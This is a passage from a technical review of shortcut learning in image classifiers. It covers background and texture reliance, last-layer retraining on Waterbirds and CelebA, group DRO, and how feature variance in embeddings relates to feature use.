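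One person screened all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 directions. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes. A cue did not have to be common to qualify. For example, a bird feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

Network-generated images are weak evidence about how classifiers treat photographs, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Networks labelled graffiti as a freight car, eucalyptus leaves as a koala and bees on a bird feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The team used 100 of the cues to build a test collection, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs per cue.

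This is direct evidence that a bird feeder can be enough to trigger the label "hummingbird". It does not show how often that happens, because photographs were kept only if at least two of four classifiers got them wrong. The feeder is probably not necessary for the label, since most of the training photographs of hummingbirds apparently don't contain one. Ordinary test accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because the test set has few photographs of feeders without hummingbirds.

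Neuhaus and colleagues score a network by the chance that it gives a class a higher probability on a random real test image of that class than on a random photograph showing only the cue. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The network used in the search scored 0.630, probably in part because its own responses had helped select the photographs. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, scored 0.803, and 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are classes in that larger version. The best networks trained on even larger collections scored no higher than about 0.92 after fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes.

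They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the score. This raised the search network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The spurious directions therefore contributed to the wrong answers, and few of the correct answers depended on them.

### When context is legitimate evidence

Using the background is sometimes reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the spurious directions, some of the lost accuracy came from classes such as "puck", where cropping often leaves the object out of the test image, so guessing "puck" from an ice rink is sensible.

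In the Waterbirds training set, forest backgrounds appear with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so a forest favours "landbird" by about 62 to 1. The bird itself would have to provide evidence stronger than that to make "waterbird" the better answer. Water backgrounds favour waterbirds by only about 6 to 1. These odds are right if new pictures follow the training proportions, but in the balanced test set the background carries no information about the type of bird.

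A test that separates useful context from a shortcut needs pictures in which the object is plainly visible and the context points to another class. Context can reasonably decide a doubtful case, but it shouldn't overrule a clear view of a gull, which ought to count for far more than 62 to 1. A classifier that gets such pictures wrong is following a shortcut. The classifier that labelled bees as a hummingbird fails this test. An empty bird feeder is a less clear case, because the classifier has to name some class.

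The test also needs a control for how the pictures were made. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds and another on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the correct group. On original photographs, the first scored 73.2% and the second 75.0%, while a network trained on originals scored 86.0%. Most of the first network's 13-point deficit therefore came from training on pasted pictures, and less than 2 points came from losing the background's information. On pictures with random backgrounds, the first network scored 71.5% and the second 51.4%. For these nine groups, the accuracy gained from useful background information seems small compared with the errors that relying on the background can cause.

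How much a classifier should rely on the background also depends on where people will use it. A wildlife camera that stays in one forest can use the odds of seeing each animal there, but those odds would be misleading at the coast.

### Background reliance in newer encoders

Models trained on captions instead of class labels still show the effect. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared vision transformers of the same size trained on the same large collection of captioned pictures, with a new linear readout trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. With CLIP's training objective, accuracy was 96.0% on the originals, 89.4% with backgrounds from the same group and 77.3% with random backgrounds. With SigLIP's objective, which judges each picture-caption pair separately, the figures were 96.4%, 89.4% and 78.4%. A third objective, proposed in the same paper, did somewhat better on all three sets.

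The gaps between same-group and random backgrounds, 12.1 and 11.1 points, are only slightly smaller than the 2020 ResNet-50's 14.3 points. However, the new readouts were trained only on photographs in which the background matched the object. A readout could have come to rely on the background even if its encoder represented the object well, so we can't tell from these results whether the problem lies in the encoder or the readout.

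*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) changed only the background in 23,176 composite pictures, keeping the bird, its position and its size constant. It tested OpenAI's and LAION's versions of CLIP, as well as SigLIP. In all 12 comparisons, moving birds to the matching type of background, land or water, raised accuracy, and moving them from their usual type to the other lowered it. The study also exchanged backgrounds of the same type, such as one forest for another. On average, the lead of the originally predicted class changed 1.39 to 1.93 times as much when the type changed as when it stayed the same. Any change of scene therefore moves the scores considerably, and switching between land and water moves them more. According to the paper, scene variation and pasting artefacts limit causal conclusions.

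The size of the effect varies greatly between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds, and mostly found large drops for the same classes in each version. This suggests that the cause lies largely in the classes and their photographs. In one exception, a class had a relative drop of about 80% in one version and 20% in another. *Corner Cases* (2025) removed the object and filled in the gap. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, still recognised classes such as snorkel, bobsled and gondola, so the surroundings can be enough. However, filling in the gap may itself restore a clue. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling gaps with neural networks because a network might, for instance, fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

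Vision encoders in chatbots that accept images show similar effects. *SpurLens* (2025) trained new linear classifiers on the encoder of one such chatbot, Qwen2-VL. These classifiers misclassified objects much more often when the usual accompanying cues were missing. Their average drop in accuracy was similar to the full model's, but the two sets of drops for individual classes correlated only weakly to moderately (0.25 by value and 0.48 by rank). The encoder probably explains part of the full model's problem.

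Photographs of animals in unusual places require no pasting, but they differ from ordinary photographs in more than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) re-examined CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs split into common and uncommon backgrounds. The accuracy gap between the two sets remained after the backgrounds were replaced with grey and the pictures were cropped to the animal. The animals in the uncommon settings must therefore have been harder to recognise for other reasons, perhaps their pose or the lighting, so the original gap overstates how much classifiers rely on the background.

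### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

A single accuracy gap may combine different kinds of error. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns in the location of the evidence a network uses. They studied five datasets: faces, chest X-rays, tissue samples, skin lesions and a rebuilt version of Waterbirds.

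For each dataset, they trained three networks of the same design. The audited network learned the task from data with a strong spurious correlation, a reference network learned it from roughly balanced data, and a cue network learned to predict the spurious cue. For every test picture, they made heatmaps of the regions that contributed to each network's answer and ranked the regions. They then used linear regression to remove from the audited and cue networks' rankings the part that the reference network's ranking could explain. Where the remainders agree, the audited network's evidence resembles a cue detector's more than the task alone would explain. A similar calculation that swaps the reference and cue networks gives a map of task evidence. They described each picture's two maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups.

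In the face dataset, the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. Of the ten most typical pictures of one group, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the network misclassified nine of the ten. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious cue was the patient's sex. The shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs. In Waterbirds, task evidence was concentrated in the middle of the image, where the birds usually are, while shortcut evidence was spread out.

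The groups also helped predict errors. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. Across datasets and network designs, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

The rebuilt Waterbirds dataset shows that a shortcut's strength depends on how many exceptions the training data contain. With 500 pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, Achara and colleagues found only minimal accuracy gaps between groups, so they cut these to 100 landbirds on water and 100 waterbirds on land among 10,000 pictures. A vision transformer then had a 42-point accuracy gap between its best and worst groups, compared with 6 points after balanced training. For a ResNet-50, the gaps were 24 and 3 points. Some birds appear in both the training and test sets, so the accuracies may be higher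 than they would be for new birds.

Several patterns do not necessarily mean several different cues. Achara and colleagues themselves set the number of patterns at eight for their main analyses. A heatmap also shows where evidence lies but not what it consists of, so the same kind of water on the left of one picture and on the right of another could produce two patterns. Their method also requires users to know the spurious cue in advance, unlike the search by Neuhaus and colleagues.

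Achara and colleagues tested the maps by masking parts of the pictures. Covering regions with strong task evidence generally reduced accuracy more than covering random regions, so the task maps identify information the network uses. The evidence for the shortcut maps was weaker. Masking their regions in Waterbirds left overall accuracy largely unchanged but widened the gap between groups, the opposite of what removing a shortcut should do. Achara and colleagues call the masking tests inconclusive, since covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the training images. When they instead suppressed shortcut regions and amplified task regions inside the network, the gaps generally shrank.

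## Recovering unused information from the same network

When a classifier labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, its embedding may contain too little information about the gull, or its readout may give the forest too much weight. To tell which, researchers freeze the encoder, so that every picture keeps its embedding, and train a new linear readout on pictures in which the bird and background don't match. If the new readout does well on further pictures of this kind, the embedding contained the information and the original readout made too little use of it. Swapping backgrounds can't distinguish the two explanations, because the classifier gives the wrong answer in either case.

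### Decoding shape from networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and showed them the cue-conflict pictures. They trained two linear classifiers on a layer's activations, one to predict each picture's shape category and the other to predict its texture category. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time.

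Using the output of AlexNet's final convolutional layer, the new classifiers correctly identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures. Using the output of a late layer in ResNet-50, they identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures. ResNet-50's own classifications matched the shape in only 15.7% of the pictures and the texture in 44.9%, so the new classifier identified about four times as many shapes as the network itself.

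The comparison between shape and texture probably favours shape. For each test, Hermann and colleagues held out one of the ten object photographs and one of the three texture pictures in every category. Their test sets contained about 40% of the cue-conflict pictures, which is the share with at least one held-out source (1 − 9/10 × 2/3). If they divided the pictures this way, three-quarters of the test pictures used an object photograph that the classifier had been trained on in other textures, but only one-sixth used a texture picture from training, which would have made the shape test easier. The result still shows that shape is decodable, since recognising a familiar outline under a new texture requires information other than the texture.

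Shape became harder to decode closer to the output. In AlexNet, shape accuracy fell through the fully connected layers while texture accuracy rose. The last block of ResNet-50 computes a vector of 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions, and the network averages these vectors to produce the embedding. Shape accuracy fell at this step. A linear readout of all 49 vectors can reproduce any linear readout of their average, but not the reverse, because averaging discards where each feature was. The 66.2% figure was measured before the averaging, so shape accuracy from the embedding itself is lower.

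A new readout helps only if its training pictures separate shape from texture. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a similar AlexNet and retrained everything after them on ordinary photographs. The shape bias hardly changed, falling from 30.6% to 29.9%. A linear readout attached directly to the last convolutional layer and trained on ordinary photographs had a shape bias of only 33.2%, although shape is easy to decode from that layer.

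### A different measure of shape, layer by layer

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, concluded that the last few layers hold most of a network's shape information, which seems to contradict the decline towards the output. They measured correlations instead of training classifiers to name shapes. They repainted photographs of single objects in five textures each and formed two sets of pairs. A shape pair was one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair was two different kinds of object in the same texture. For each entry of a layer's vector, they calculated the correlation, across many pairs, between its values for the two images in a pair. An entry that varies with shape but not texture should have a high correlation over shape pairs and a low one over texture pairs.

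Islam and colleagues added up the correlations for each set of pairs and converted the totals into the shares of the layer's entries that represent shape, texture and everything else. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the shape share rose from 12.5% in the first of five stages to 17.0% in the last, while the texture share fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. The last stage's shares correspond to 349 entries for shape and 692 for texture out of 2,048.

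These numbers are not literal counts of shape units, because the formula gives every category a share above zero. Even a BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches received 276 shape entries, only 73 fewer than the ResNet-50. Islam and colleagues define shape as the object's silhouette, but the two members of a shape pair also have the same internal contours and background layout.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Islam and colleagues compared early stages with late ones, while Hermann and colleagues found the decline in ResNet-50 at the very end. The two measures can also change independently. If one entry in a hundred encoded the shape category perfectly, a linear classifier could identify every shape, although the shape share would be tiny. The texture share also fell through ResNet-50 while texture became easier to decode through AlexNet, possibly because early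 filters respond directly to surface patterns, but identifying a pattern as elephant skin requires combining the responses of many filters. Both studies found more texture than shape late in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

A network can also name a shape without keeping a full record of it. Islam and colleagues fitted a small readout to draw silhouettes from the internal vectors of a network trained on repainted photographs. In one example, the network correctly labelled a bird, but the readout could recover only part of its outline.

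### Retraining only the readout

Decoding shows that information is available, but a probe for 16 shapes is not a working classifier for the original task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the readout and tested the repaired classifier on the task that it had been getting wrong. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

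1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the full training set.
2. Discard the readout, and compute embeddings for a small balanced set of pictures in which every combination of class and spurious cue is equally common.
3. Rescale each embedding entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a new linear readout by logistic regression. Add a penalty λΣ|w| on the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
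4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

In a balanced set, the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so giving it weight doesn't make a readout more accurate. The penalty matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) has only about 500 pictures, while the embedding has 2,048 entries. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower.

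On Waterbirds, the new readout raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. Blond men make up only 1% of the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some fall is expected because the shortcut gives the right answer for the common combinations of class and cue.

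When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds pictures alone, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. Those pictures were therefore not enough to learn the task, and most of the useful information must have come from the encoder.

They also varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation used to train the original network. Across eight combinations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with the original readout and from 88.0% to 93.1% with a new one. Worst-group accuracy with the original readout is therefore a poor guide to what the encoder has learned, since networks that differ widely on it can have almost equally useful embeddings.

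Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer a reason why changing the readout can be enough. They trained small two-layer networks on lists of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten core entries, and the product of four other entries served as a spurious cue that matched the label 90% of the time. One group of hidden units came to respond to the core entries and another to the spurious ones. The spurious group persisted even after the network learned the core feature, and retraining the readout helped mainly by lowering the weights on that group. Qiu and colleagues report the same mechanism on other datasets. If each unit had mixed the two features, a linear readout would have had more trouble separating them.

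### When the background outvotes the bird

A simpler test keeps the original readout and removes the spurious cue from the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training pictures, and a fourth on birds against plain grey. They then tested all four on birds with and without backgrounds.

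| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without exceptions such as waterbirds on land. It misclassified most of the worst group, but classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on those images. Its readout had not been retrained, so it must already have given the bird substantial weight.

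This can happen when a network's score for a complete picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as it was for one trained on Waterbirds. Suppose the bird adds 2 points to the correct class's lead, and the background adds 3 if it matches and subtracts 3 if it doesn't. The correct class then leads by 5 on a matching background and by 2 on grey, but trails by 1 on a mismatched background. Encoder A and its readout behave the same way, with texture in place of the background.

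Worst-group accuracy can be misleading, because unfamiliar scenery can apparently lower it by about as much as a learned shortcut. The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned a link between birds and scenery during that training. Yet it scored only 75.2% with backgrounds, about the same as the network trained on the standard 95% data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious cue. When bird and background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, and removing the birds raised it to 92.7%. Which cue acted as the shortcut therefore depended on the labels rather than on a fixed bias toward backgrounds.

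### How much of the gap lies in the readout

To divide an error between encoder and readout, we need to estimate how well the same architecture could perform if the whole network were trained. For Waterbirds and CelebA, a reasonable reference is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains all layers to help the worst-performing group. For shape bias, Kirichenko and colleagues compared new readouts with ResNet-50s trained in full on the same pictures, either repainted ImageNet photographs alone or a mixture of repainted and ordinary ones. The last column below is the improvement from a new readout divided by the improvement from training the whole network.

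| Measure | Original | New readout | Whole network | Readout's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | all |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 99% |
| Shape bias, repainted photographs | 21.4% | 34.0% | 81.4% | 21% |
| Shape bias, mixture | 21.4% | 30.6% | 34.7% | 69% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, then, almost the whole gap comes from the readout. For shape bias, a new readout achieves about two-thirds of the modest change from full training on the mixture, but only about a fifth of the large change from training on repainted photographs alone. Islam and colleagues' measure also indicates that training on repainted photographs alone changes the encoder. The shape share in ResNet-50's last stage was 26.2% instead of 17.0%, although the first three stages hardly differed.

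The 21% is best read as a lower bound on what a readout could do, since another balanced set might teach it to discount texture better than repainted photographs did. Training the readout on repainted photographs also lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, while training it on the mixture lowered accuracy only to 74.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite another network, a ResNet-50, as evidence that shape bias depends heavily on the readout. Geirhos and colleagues had trained it on repainted and ordinary photographs together, then on ordinary ones alone. It did better than the standard network on several tests, including one of unusual renderings of objects, but its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that its encoder had good shape features but the readout gave them too little weight. Islam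 and colleagues' measure supports this only weakly, since the same kind of training produced 376 shape entries, compared with 349 in the standard network. The final training on ordinary photographs may also have changed the encoder back.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied reliance on ImageNet backgrounds by training new readouts on a standard ResNet-50 to classify the nine groups of ImageNet-9. A readout trained on the original photographs scored about 92% on objects against black, but 86% on objects with random backgrounds. Training the readout on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on both kinds of test picture, and also on objects in front of paintings. When the training set also included original photographs, accuracy on originals fell only slightly. Part of this network's reliance on backgrounds therefore comes from the readout.

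### Whether robust training improves the encoder

Group DRO's high worst-group accuracy could come from a better encoder or a better readout. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by fitting a new readout to balanced data for every trained network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new readouts, it was 91.1% for the ordinary network and 90.0% for the group DRO network.

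The pattern held across six datasets, four of images and two of text. After readout retraining, none of the robust training methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 percentage points. Retraining the readout also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the test pictures came from later years than the training pictures. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting existing features better.

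Chest X-rays were an exception, because retraining the readout often brought little improvement. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue was a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. Izmailov and colleagues think the original readouts may already have weighted the features correctly. The remaining errors would then come from the encoder or from images that are hard to classify by any method.

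A new readout leaves the spurious cue in the embedding. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier trained to predict the background from the embedding of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was about 91% accurate on its worst group. Training on Waterbirds didn't consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training in many networks, even though it was a useful shortcut.

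The choice of encoder mattered more than robust training. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Those with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after readout retraining, with no clear difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did best, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A better encoder can therefore improve somewhat on ResNet-50's 92.9% on Waterbirds, although training with group DRO did not produce one.

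### What ImageNet pretraining supplies

The ResNet-50s in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds or CelebA. ImageNet contains many images of birds, so the encoder may have learned good features for birds before it was trained on data with the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by changing which training the encoder received. All the figures are worst-group accuracies.

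| Encoder training | Waterbirds, original readout | Waterbirds, new readout | CelebA, original readout | CelebA, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | none | 88.7% | none | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the worst-group accuracy came from pretraining. With a pretrained encoder that had not been trained on Waterbirds, the new readout reached 88.7%, and training the encoder on Waterbirds added about 4 points. Without pretraining, the readout reached only 53.9% on this two-class task. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, very few for training a ResNet-50 from random weights, so the low accuracy may have as much to do with the amount of data as with the shortcut.

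Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a stronger encoder, a large ConvNeXt trained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, including many of the bird species in Waterbirds. With a new readout, it reached 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

The CelebA results are better evidence that a network can learn a core feature while relying on a shortcut. With an encoder trained only on CelebA, a new readout reached 85.0%, compared with 39.8% for the original readout. A new readout reached only 73.1% with an encoder trained on ImageNet alone, which also shows that the CelebA encoder learned something useful about hair from the portraits. On satellite images, which look little like ImageNet photographs, training on the target images improved accuracy after readout retraining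 for every network that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

Kirichenko and colleagues also removed all the exceptions from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new readout. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. Both encoders had ImageNet pretraining, so this doesn't show that the core feature can be learned from data without exceptions. On CelebA, reusing exceptions from the encoder's training data gave only 80.7%. This may be because an encoder gives pictures it has memorised embeddings that are unusually easy to classify, so a readout fitted to them generalises less well to new pictures.

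### Perfect correlations and suppressed features

To test encoders without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, artificial pictures with two halves. The top half shows the spurious cue, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a small ResNet from random weights, then fitted a new readout to balanced pictures.

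When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the new readout performed almost as well as a network trained without the spurious half. When the halves always matched, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new readout still did well on the digits and clothes but failed on the cars and trucks.

Decoding the core feature accurately after training under perfect correlation doesn't prove that a network learned the feature from the task. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the top digits, then fitted readouts to classify the bottom halves. The readouts reached 92.1% accuracy on coats versus dresses, 92.5% on 7s versus 9s, and 61.4% on cars versus trucks. Networks trained on complete pictures under perfect correlation did clearly better than this control only on the 7s and 9s, where they reached 99%. For clothes, general-purpose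 edge and stroke detectors would explain the result just as well.

Another experiment shows how recovery changes as exceptions become rarer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. A network trained without this colour correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. The shortfall from that figure can be split into what a new readout recovers and what it doesn't.

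| Pictures with the usual colour | Original readout | New readout | Recovered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 8.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 26.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 50.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 80.4 points | 14.1 points |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 77.3 points | 17.2 points |

Up to 95%, nearly all the damage is in the readout. Above that, where there are fewer exceptions, a sizeable part of it is in the encoder. The two bottom rows look identical with the original readouts, so only retraining the readouts shows how much digit information remains. As with the clothes, some of this information may come from general-purpose stroke detectors.

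Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found cases in which the core information is missing. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the pair trained networks on synthetic datasets with several predictive features, varied how strongly each feature correlated with the label, and tried to decode the features from the internal vectors. Some predictive features were not represented. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that networks usually retain the core features on more realistic datasets. Their own car-and-truck result is an exception. It combines a perfect correlation with a large difference in difficulty, since a digit is much easier to recognise than a small photograph of a vehicle. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reported forgetting in deep layers, which would limit a new readout in the same way.

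### When the core feature is noisy

Waterbirds and CelebA also make recovery easier because their labels follow the core feature closely. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training pictures. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) studies what happens when the core feature is an unreliable guide to the label, for instance because annotators make mistakes.

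Their theory treats the label as a number y. Let a be the prediction from the core feature, so that y equals a plus core noise with variance c². In training, the spurious cue gives a second measurement b, equal to y plus spurious noise with variance s². The best prediction from both is the weighted average

αa + (1 − α)b, where α = s²/(c² + s²).

The less noisy measurement gets more weight. Using both the core feature and the spurious cue gives a smaller error than using either alone, so keeping the core feature reduces training error even when the spurious cue is strong.

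Now suppose the embedding has a single entry, which training has made equal to this average. On test pictures, b no longer contains y and is only noise with variance s², so the embedding is αa plus (1 − α) times that noise. A new readout can only multiply the entry by a constant. Multiplying by 1/α restores a but also magnifies the noise, whose variance becomes ((1 − α)/α)²s² = c⁴/s². Estimating y from a alone would already give an error variance of c², so the total is c²(1 + c²/s²).

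This error is 25% above the minimum if the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, and five times the minimum if it has four times the variance. A smaller multiplier would reduce the error in the second case but would recover only part of a. Ye and colleagues prove that the error of a two-layer linear network after long training is at most 1 + c²/s² times the minimum when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. When the core noise is larger, they prove that the error stays above the minimum and can be many times as large.

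Real encoders are nonlinear and have far more than one entry, so Ye and colleagues also tested the prediction on images. They started with ImageNet encoders, changed some labels to add core noise, and compared the accuracy of new readouts before and after ordinary training on the target data. On Dominoes pictures, training raised the new readouts' accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was smaller than the spurious noise, but lowered it by as much as 12 points when the core noise was larger. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no core noise and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. Training already lowered accuracy at 6% core noise, just above the 5% spurious noise. On CelebA, the benefit only shrank, from 2.5 points to 0.5.

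Ye and colleagues' remedy protects part of the pretrained encoder. They use PCA to find the directions in which the pretrained embeddings of the target pictures vary most, and freeze these directions to make up a quarter of the new embedding. A second copy of the encoder, trained on the labels in the ordinary way, supplies the other three-quarters. They then fit a new readout to both parts. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% when they trained the whole encoder before fitting the readout. With no core noise, their remedy scored slightly lower, at 94.5% compared with 95.0%. These figures aren't comparable with Kirichenko and colleagues', because Ye and colleagues divided the pictures into groups by background alone.

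The frozen part seems to account for the improvement. When Ye and colleagues took the entire embedding from the frozen PCA directions, without training the encoder further, worst-group accuracy at 10% core noise was 93.1%, slightly higher than with the mixed embedding. The protected features came from ImageNet, so the remedy depends on a pretrained encoder that already represents the core feature.

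## Networks built to use known features, and how their embeddings look

Retraining a readout can recover information missing from the original answers, but only about features someone thinks to test. Nobody has a complete list of the features a network uses to classify photographs. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial tasks that require particular features, then check whether the usual plots and measurements of the embedding reveal those features.

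### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to predict several unrelated features of the same input, with a separate output for each. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which can't be determined from any three of them. The other 27 entries were noise. By the end of training, the network predicted both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

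Lampinen and colleagues then measured each feature's share of the variance in the embedding. Let h be the embedding of an input and f the value of a feature, both with their averages subtracted. Linear regression finds the vector w for which wf comes closest to h over many inputs. The feature's share is

R² = 1 − (average of |h − wf|²) / (average of |h|²).

This is 1 if the feature's value is enough to predict the whole embedding, and 0 if it doesn't help at all.

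In *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variance shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible influence. Someone who saw only this plot could reasonably conclude that the network computed the easy feature and nothing else.

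The information about the hard feature lay in directions with less variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A t-SNE map showed the hard feature somewhat better than the plot did when there was only one easy feature. With several easy features, the hard one was difficult to find in the map too, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters.

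### What changes a feature's share

Networks usually learn simple features first, so the gap might come from the order of learning rather than the difficulty. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to master the hard feature before they added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share. When they trained a network on both features from the start, the easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard one was improving fastest.

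Another part of the gap exists because networks can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. The simplest case is whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might have units for "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", while another might have units for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1". A linear readout can get the answer from either pair, but a regression on the answer alone misses some of the variance that the units produce.

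Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs, which covers every way of computing the hard feature from those inputs. The gap stayed large when they trained both features together, but it disappeared when they trained the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature had a slightly larger share. Learning order and the variety of possible computations together seem to explain most of the difference.

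Features present in only 10% of the inputs had smaller shares than equally difficult features present in half of them. Frequency alone explains part of this difference. If a feature's presence shifts the embedding by a fixed vector, the variance it produces is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. This factor is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would have a smaller share even if it shifted the embedding just as far.

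Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features, one after another. In the layer just before the output scores, features reported earlier generally had larger shares. The order was random in each of the 128 datasets, so the features themselves can't explain the effect.

These tendencies are common but not universal. Deeper networks had larger gaps, while width made little difference. When networks were trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up with a slightly larger share than the easy one.

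### Share of variance and use

A feature with a small share of the variance can be fully usable, because a readout can compensate for its scale. For example, an embedding could be (3e, p), where e is +1 or −1 for the easy feature and p is +1 or −1 for the hard one. The easy feature then has nine-tenths of the variance and the hard one a tenth, which is close to the ratio in the trained network. A readout that uses the sign of each entry makes no errors on either feature.

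Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the trained network used both features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the typical embeddings with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test input. It didn't change the answers about the other feature, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature than about the other one. Likewise, in the toy embedding, a shift of just over 1 reverses p, while reversing e takes a shift of more than 3.

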